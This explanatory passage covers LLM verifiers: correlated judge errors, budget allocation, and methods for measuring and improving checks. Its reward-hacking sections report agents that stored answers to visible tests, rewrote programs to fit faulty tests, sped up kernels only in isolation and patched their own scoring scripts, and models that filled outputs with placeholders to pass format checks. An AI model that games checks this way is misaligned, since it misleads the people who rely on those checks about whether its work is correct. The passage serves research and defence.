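A common remedy for an unreliable LLM judge is to ask several and follow the majority. Iyengar tested this with eight judges and 100 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a judge picked at random, and the system compared one call with the majority of nine. The two sets of problems were MATH-500, a selection from MATH, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions:

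| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Average precision ceiling, one call | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average precision ceiling, nine calls | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| Change in success with 64 attempts | Almost none | +4.8 points |

Making nine calls did not help on MATH-500 because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote almost always accepts such answers. On GPQA, most wrong answers were accepted by only a minority of the judges, so the vote rejected more of them.

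The odds formula gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that one call accepts a right answer and a wrong answer, and Tₖ and Fₖ the same probabilities for a majority of k calls. More calls lower the precision ceiling of a task if:

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls lowers precision if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of wrong answers each have a 5% chance of fooling the judge, and the other 60% each have a 75% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many calls accepts about 60%, because it nearly always rejects the first group and accepts the second.

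The effect on precision then depends on how the judges treat correct answers. Suppose 40% of attempts are correct, and every judge accepts the same 90% of them. More calls can't change those verdicts, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, the majority accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. The false acceptance rate rises from 47% to 60% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether extra judges help.

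Requiring every judge to accept an answer would reject more wrong answers but, as with repeated checks of a proof, would not reject those that fool every judge. If 5% of wrong answers fool every judge and 20% of attempts are correct (p = 0.2), at most 83% of accepted answers would be correct, even if the judges never reject a correct answer.

### Shared errors among judges

A standard formula from survey statistics describes how much information a panel loses when its members make the same errors. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err together. A panel of k judges is then worth this many independent ones:

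k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the number of judges k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding 27 more would raise that only to 1.7. Keeping three judges but reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise it to 2.1.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation among the models was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to 94%, even when they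 could use the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The "correct" label in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on another task, choosing the better of two responses.

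Newer models are more accurate but can be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, although they come from three companies.

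Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors less alike, but it didn't always give the best verdicts:

| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The 11-judge panel had the highest effective number of independent judges, but the three strongest models were more accurate on their own. On a set of safety questions, where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number measures how much separate evidence a panel supplies and doesn't predict the accuracy of its vote. The vote's accuracy also depends on how good the individual judges are.

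Similar patterns appear when models answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

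Nobody has established why strong models tend to share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, even though only the hardest questions are left for strong models to get wrong. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on RewardBench, the correlation between strong judges hardly changed. They also trained three small models further on people's preferences, a common step in building AI assistants, and the models' errors became slightly less alike, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

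### Shared failures among generators

Failures that generators share limit coverage in a similar way. On MATH, the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. Splitting the attempts between the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been unrelated. A second generator helps only if it does better on the tasks the first keeps failing, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

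Even in a large pool, systems fail on some of the same tasks. Iyengar tallied the results of 175 agent systems on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks that no system resolved and 67 that fewer than 5% resolved.

Differences in difficulty between problems also make a single model's coverage rise more slowly than its average accuracy suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts on MATH. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

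### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Someone with a fixed budget has to decide how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much to spend on checking. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, bases these decisions on a trial with known answers:

1. Each generator makes several attempts, typically 8 to 64, at a sample of tasks.
2. The method estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how much the failures of different generators and repeated checks overlap.
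3. It puts these estimates into an extended version of the success formula and predicts the result of each combination that the budget allows.
4. It picks the combination with the highest prediction and uses it on new tasks.

On tasks outside the trial, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, in a test with a simulated verifier, because small budgets didn't allow even one of its attempts. Making nine judge calls per answer lost 3.8 points on GPQA, even though extra calls helped there, because each call used as much of the budget as another attempt. Making only one call lost 2.6 points. When the method treated errors as independent, its losses were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

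For the software agent, the method used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. We would expect this pattern from the lenient and strict verifiers in the first table. With two or more attempts, choosing the highest-scoring patch did better than any fixed threshold, perhaps because it always returned a patch.

The trial has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar forecast results for the 175 agent systems from a few of the oldest, every method badly underestimated how many tasks the newer systems would solve.

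In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that when a budget covers many tasks, making one attempt at each unsolved task in turn is better than retrying one task until it is solved. A failure suggests that the task is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on another task. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its false acceptance and false rejection rates sum to less than 1, which means it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

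Iyengar tested a related policy in simulations based on measured results from competition programming. The system stopped work on a task at the first accepted program and put the resources this saved into unsolved tasks, choosing the most promising task and generator each time. This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. The gain was small partly because none of the generators could solve most of the tasks.

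## When outputs pass the checks but miss the goal

The calculations so far have assumed that false acceptances happen by chance. Repeated revision against a fixed check can make them much more common, because the loop keeps changing the draft until a version passes.

Suppose the word counter for the water shutoff notice splits the text at spaces. A generator whose draft is 19 words too long can delete 19 words, or it can join words with hyphens until the count drops below 100. The hyphenated draft is no shorter, but it passes, and rerunning the counter won't catch the problem because it applies the same rule each time. An LLM judge that overlooks a fault at random, by contrast, may catch it on a second reading.

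A larger share of accepted drafts is wrong on harder tasks, where correct fixes are rarer but drafts that pass the checks and miss the goal may be just as easy to find. The same happens when selecting among many attempts. An error rate measured on ordinary first drafts may not reveal this problem.

Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the goal it stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but reward hacking can also happen within a single session, while the model's weights stay fixed. It doesn't require an intention to cheat.

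### Reward hacking within a session

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in edits of 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. People with a background in the humanities scored every version against the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions from the same run.

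With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

A fresh copy of the judge, shown one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. This rules out general leniency as the cause. It also counts against Pan and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, since a fresh copy would have the same blind spots. The conversation seems to have inflated the scores, perhaps because it showed the author following the judge's advice. But neither explanation fully accounts for why the gap from the human scores became statistically insignificant when the two copies saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Having a fresh copy score the final draft takes little extra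 work.

Pan and colleagues contrast their result with another study from 2024, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging and also made them more toxic. This happened because the score covered only engagement, with no constraint on toxicity.

Newer models can go wrong in a similar way when a check is faulty. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected results of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program had to fail both. After every attempt, the model saw one failed visible test and revised its program. The researchers scored the programs on correct hidden tests. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than before. With the original, correct visible tests, Claude improved from round to round.

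GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest test, then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude's errors more often accumulated. Most models rarely hard-coded the answer to a particular input. More often, they started solving a different problem, apparently after concluding that they had misread the original, which is harder for a reviewer to spot. The models gave the faulty tests priority even though the problem statement contradicted them, which weakens the argument that they were reasonably trusting their tests, as programmers usually do.

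### Tests the agent sees and tests it doesn't

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate the quality of a large program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser, which reads structured text, to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

The agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The measure of reward hacking is:

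gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The gap means little without the pass rates, because a program that passes every test and a program that fails every test both have a gap of zero.

In about 2,000 runs, the researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out rates varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two rates was 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. No method was best for every agent. Tree search, which can branch from any earlier version of the program, gave Codex its highest held-out score but OpenCode its largest gap.

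The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit is weak, with length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

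Part of this growth may come from sparser testing. The short tasks have about 10 visible tests per thousand lines of reference code, and the long ones have about one. Larger programs also have more features that must work together, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of features. The benchmark can't separate the effect of longer tasks from that of sparser testing, although real projects may well have both.

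Models that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice exam had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests, though even the strongest model had a gap. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gaps were smaller because the stronger models passed more of the held-out tests.

Longer search didn't reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and for Codex and Claude Code it increased in the later steps. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows a clearer trend. Agents rewrote kernels, which are small routines for graphics processors, to make them faster. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the success rates on the two grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

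Some of those failures may have been real improvements. If a kernel takes up a hundredth of the training time, making it twice as fast cuts training time by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could hide. Such small improvements would explain the widening gap only if the later steps produced more of them.

The team also tried having the agent review its own history for signs of reward hacking. When the agent did this after every improvement in the visible score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

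### Gaming or failure to generalise

The word "hacking" suggests that an agent found a shortcut, but a gap can also appear when the agent tried to build the whole system and failed. Four programs from the study show how different the causes can be. The figures are percentages of tests passed:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that stores answers to the visible tests | 97 | 0 | 97 |
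| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Compiler built under human supervision | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

The first program is a shortcut. A compiler should translate any valid program into machine instructions, but Codex wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the visible test programs and produced their expected output. The search had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it selected the useless program because that program scored higher on the visible tests. The selection rule therefore contributed as much to the failure as the generator did.

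By contrast, Zhao and colleagues don't consider the database failure deliberate. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and these pieces didn't share the information a combined query needs. They found that such failures were far more common than deliberate exploits, especially with weaker models. This also fits the finding that weaker models had larger gaps. If the gap mainly measured skill at finding loopholes, one might expect stronger models to have larger gaps.

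A further experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents neglected combinations only because nothing checked them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 to 9 points for the database, rose by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The missing checks were therefore the main problem in some tasks, while in others the agents probably couldn't do the work. The gap alone is hard to interpret, because harder visible tests can lower the visible pass rate and so shrink the gap without improving the program.

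Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the last compiler in the table under continuous human supervision, and its developers tested it on a large public collection of C programs. It failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of these failures were on tests of whether a compiler rejects invalid code, such as a call with too many arguments. The public collection checks only valid programs, so the specification that the tests enforced omitted this requirement. Calling this reward hacking stretches the term. The held-out score also somewhat overstates the compiler's performance, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the collection that the developers had used.

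The gap is therefore best read as how much the visible tests overstate quality, whatever the cause. Someone who relies on the program has more reason to care about the size of the gap than its cause. The cause matters more to the designer of the loop, because a stronger model may fix a database with disconnected features but won't necessarily stop a search from selecting stored answers.

### Keeping the selecting score out of sight

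One response is to guide the generator with one score and choose among its results with a different one. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built this into a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a model, using a score it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it improves the average score on data the research agent never sees.

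In an eight-day run, the system produced 99 rewrites and kept seven. The researchers then tested three agents from this sequence on kernels, which had not been used in the selection. They counted a result as hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster alone but either kept less than half of that speedup in real training or crashed there. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate one and 32% for the last. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

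The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that separating the scores caused the decline. Srikanth and colleagues report no run in which the outer loop selected agents by the visible score, so there is no baseline for comparison. They also caution that the rates don't identify which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is an instruction in the last agent's prompts to write robust solutions because hidden data will determine the score. A person could have added that instruction without an outer loop. The test also covered only 38 combinations of a kernel and a training task, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations.

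There is better evidence that the hidden score changed what the system selected. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, and the system rejected them because of the hidden score. Some of these rejections may be due to noise.

The separation was also incomplete. One task's hidden scoring script crashed whenever a test case failed, and the last agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch fixed a real fault, but if an agent's code can change how the system scores its work, a less benign patch could raise the score directly. As with formal proofs, the generator should not be able to change the statement of what counts as success.

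### When the checks become a training reward

An exploit found during a session normally ends with that session. But if the same check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes the exploit more likely in every later session. This matters even to people who only run refinement loops, because developers often train generators on the kinds of checks those loops use.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then:

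share of correct answers = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, but nothing in the reward limits q. If p rises from 50% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the average reward nearly doubles and the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%. Correctness falls at any moment when:

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Wrong answers that pass also tend to reinforce themselves, because the more often the model produces them, the more they contribute to the reward and the more strongly training favours them. In a simulation, reward and correctness both rose when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A few exploits at the beginning may therefore do little harm, but a larger share can come to dominate the model's outputs.

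The researchers then trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to produce this result and had first trained the model on examples that included exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

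Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case, and half are wrong in another. If the verifier accepts the same answers in both, the prompts, answers, rewards and weight changes are identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires outside information about which answers are right. When the researchers supplied the correct verdict for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used it to adjust training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they supplied verdicts for all of them.

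A more accurate verifier also reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two LLM judges as sources of reward on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and its scores drifted away from the panel's during training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to the panel's. The panel still considered 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's newly credited items wrong, but that share didn't rise during training.

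Training on test results can also make a model more likely to follow a wrong test. Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to repair programs, and both became better at programming. But when some visible tests were wrong, the number of edits that followed those tests rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. Part of the increase may be because the trained models wrote more correct programs, which they could then break. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data cut the numbers to 119 and 85. The second model then did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, possibly because it now rejected too much valid feedback.

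### Safeguards for a training reward

Instruction following is especially open to this kind of exploit because many of its checks test only form. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, give the example of a request for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A script can check for the brackets, but a model can pass by returning the word "title" inside them. In their experiments, a model trained without safeguards produced whole paragraphs of repeated placeholders that met the formatting rules but were meaningless.

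Their method adds three components to the training:

- **Harder instructions:** One part of the system adds constraints to a request, and a model attempts the result eight times. The system keeps the request if between one and four attempts pass. This removes tasks that are too easy, and also those that may be impossible because their constraints conflict.
- **An intent check:** An LLM judge decides whether the response does what the user wanted, apart from the formatting rules. The model earns a reward only if the response passes this check and all the others.
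- **Trip wires:** A separate set of requests invites known shortcuts, and a program counts how often the model takes one. These counts never affect the reward.

When scripts were the only reward, the model took a shortcut on as many as 65.74% of the trip-wire requests. Guo and colleagues report that the intent check reduced the hacking rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A common alternative, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, didn't prevent the shortcuts. A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that code can check, and would have been preferred on that score alone, despite its high hacking rate.

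The reward excludes the trip wires because a model trained to avoid them could learn to avoid only the patterns they detect. A low count is weaker evidence than it seems, since the program recognises only shortcuts its designers thought of. The intent check does affect the reward, so a model could in principle learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the user. The check still reduced hacking substantially with a much smaller judge, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in the training runs the researchers tried.

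For programs, designers can close some gaps in the checker itself. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend their own code over many steps, rebuilds each program from its source instead of using the finished file the agent leaves behind. For tasks that reward speed, it generates new inputs at grading time and measures speed on different inputs from those used to check correctness, so stored answers are useless. A step earns no credit if fewer tests run than the suite declares. While building the benchmark, its developers also attacked their own checks. After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solutions, to make sure it didn't reject correct work.

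## Measuring and improving unreliable verifiers

Attacking a verifier can show that it fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary outputs. To measure that, someone has to label a sample of the generator's outputs as right or wrong, without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and then run the verifier on the same sample. Comparing the verdicts with the labels shows how often the verifier accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones.

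A sample can be large and still contain little evidence about false acceptances. If 90 of 100 labelled outputs are right, only ten can expose one. Suppose the verifier correctly rejects all n wrong outputs in the sample. With a true false acceptance rate of f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate the result still allows at 95% confidence:

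f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If a verifier rejects all of 100 wrong outputs, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With only ten wrong outputs, that upper bound is 26%. Even a 3% rate can be too high on hard tasks. If only 2% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those, 62% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require testing the verifier on about 3,000 wrong outputs and having it reject them all.

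### Correcting a pass rate

Once the error rates are known, the formula for the acceptance rate in an earlier section can be turned round to estimate how many outputs are right. If A is the share the verifier accepts, r₀ the false acceptance rate and r₁ the false rejection rate, the share of right outputs is:

Q = (A − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong outputs (r₀ = 0.3) and rejects 10% of right ones (r₁ = 0.1). Its raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of a generator that is right less than 75% of the time and understates that of a better one. If the judge accepts 60% of outputs, the corrected estimate is 50%. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs labelled, their variance formula gives that estimate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either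 way, however many unlabelled outputs the judge scores. They suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. If few outputs are right, that usually means labelling more wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right outputs changes, provided that the verdict depends only on whether an output is right. That condition can fail when the generator changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives 1 − r₀ − r₁ for each judge, where 1 would be perfect:

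| Subject | Judge | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. In a simulation where the true values were 0.3 and 0.6, the shared correction was further from them than the raw pass rates were. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each generator and publishing both values with their intervals. Reusing labels then avoids much less labeling, because checking whether generators can share error rates requires labels for each one.

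Averaging error rates over tasks can mislead in the same way. Iyengar used a labelled trial to predict how much nine judge calls would help on GPQA with 64 attempts per question. Using one pair of error rates for all questions, he predicted a gain of 10.0 percentage points. Using each question's own rates, the predicted gain was 4.6 points, close to the measured 4.8, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. Error rates are therefore worth estimating for each type of task, and again whenever the generator changes.

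### Learning checks from labelled outputs

Labels can also help to build a verifier. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, search for a small set of Python programs whose joint verdict matches the labels:

1. A language model reads the task description and some labelled outputs, and writes several sets of checks. Each check returns true or false, and an output usually has to pass every check in its set.
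2. The system runs each set on the labelled outputs and calculates its F1, a score that is high only if errors in both directions are rare. It adds a bonus for sets it has seldom revised and another for sets that judge more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones correctly. It subtracts a penalty for each check.
3. It picks the set with the highest total. The model sees up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections by that set, and diagnoses the loopholes and the overly strict rules.
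4. The model writes up to three revised sets, which join the pool. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1 and prefers the smaller set in a tie.

The final sets contained between one and six checks. In the main test, GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs and each benchmark's own scorer supplied the labels. The table shows the best set for each benchmark. "Transfer" is the F1 of the same set on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the last two columns give GPT-4.1's accuracy before and after it could call the checks as tools:

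| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | F1 at start | F1 after search | Transfer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 60 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 182 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| ComplexFuncBench (function calls) | 240 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 300 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7 | 51.7 |

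The largest F1 gain was 55.0 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, for the checks GPT-5.4 wrote for ComplexFuncBench. Part of that gain reflects a very low starting score. The published figures are consistent with an F1 averaged over right and wrong outputs, and on that scale a verifier that rejects everything would score 27.7. The score can also rise without the verifier getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 mini's checks for IFBench rose from 25.7 to 39.5, which is exactly the difference between accepting every output and rejecting every output.

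The method used the same labelled outputs to guide the search, tune the bonuses and penalties, and calculate the final F1, so those scores probably overstate performance on new tasks. GPT-4.1 also used the finished checks on the tasks that had supplied the labels, so the 17-point rise on IFBench may shrink on unfamiliar instructions. Part of that rise may also come from the extra chance to revise. Applying the checks to the other generator's outputs is a better test, though still on the same tasks, and the results were uneven. The score for GPT-5.4's function-call checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7 on those outputs, no better than before the search.

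Some checks are weaker than their scores suggest. One check in the best AIME set compares the final answer with a "reference answer" and rejects the output if there is none. A language model fills in such fields from the task and the output, so unless the task data included the answer, this check compares one model's answer with another's. A check in the LiveCodeBench set looks for words such as "probably" and "maybe", which a generator can delete without fixing the program.

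AutoPyVerifier reduces both kinds of error only as far as they appear in the labelled sample. It can't correct wrong labels or account for faults missing from the sample. It suits tasks where people can judge outputs reliably but doing so takes a lot of effort. They can label a few hundred outputs, and programs can then check the next several thousand.

### Dividing constraints between code and a model

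A different approach needs no labels because it takes the constraints from the instruction itself. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that relates them, such as "A and (B or C)". It then writes a Python program to check each logic constraint, such as a word count, and a short prompt for an LLM judge to check each semantic one, such as a positive tone. If a program still crashes after three attempts to fix it, the judge checks that constraint instead. A logic solver then puts the verdicts into the formula and decides whether the output satisfies the instruction.

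Su and colleagues tested this on 820 pieces of English writing, of which 429 broke their instructions. Every method in the table used GPT-4.1. The rates use wrong outputs and right outputs as their denominators, whereas the paper divides both by all 820:

| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 9.6% | 44.2% |
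| Three judges in debate | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Formula and solver, with a judge for every constraint | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Full system, with code for logic constraints | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The plain judge accepted most texts that had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. The optimised prompt mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections, while the full system sharply reduced false acceptances and only slightly increased false rejections. Writing code for the logic constraints accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

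In all 23 of the remaining false acceptances, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the constraints. Passing the original text directly to the program would avoid this. Of the 18 remaining false rejections, 12 were misjudgements of topic or tone, which code can't fix. Su and colleagues tested no other semantic constraints because they considered these two the least subjective. Real requests often depend on vaguer qualities, and the system is no more accurate on those than its judge.

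The generated checks also depend on the model that writes them. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions and turned some questions about topic into keyword searches. Its F1 fell from 66.6 as a plain judge to 37.3 in the full system. Its false acceptance rate fell from about 84% to 7%, but its false rejection rate rose from 4% to 76%. A verifier with these error rates would be a poor filter for a single draft but more useful for choosing among many attempts.

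### Weighting many weak verifiers

When neither code nor a single judge is reliable, a system can combine many verifiers and give the more accurate ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) presents Weaver, which estimates those weights with very few labels. Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, drops the verifiers that seem uninformative, and infers the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with one another.

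A simplified case illustrates the inference. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of three verifiers errs independently and equally often in both directions. If verifier i is right with probability aᵢ, then for any pair:

2 × (share of answers on which i and j agree) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

If the three pairs of verifiers agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of answers, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The only accuracies above one half that fit are 90%, 80% and 60%, and finding them doesn't require knowing which answers are right. If the best verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 9, and the rejections divide them by 4 and by 1.5. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, so the answer has a 60% chance of being right, although a majority vote would reject it.

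The full method estimates each verifier's two error rates separately, and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are right overall. Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied it with 33 open models as verifiers, choosing among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
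|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote among the answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Coverage (a perfect verifier) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weighting the verifiers clearly mattered, since the unweighted average did little better than taking the first answer. The paper also explores grouping questions by their observed share of right answers, which a user without labels wouldn't know. Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, but a small model trained to imitate their combined score kept more than 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of that computation.

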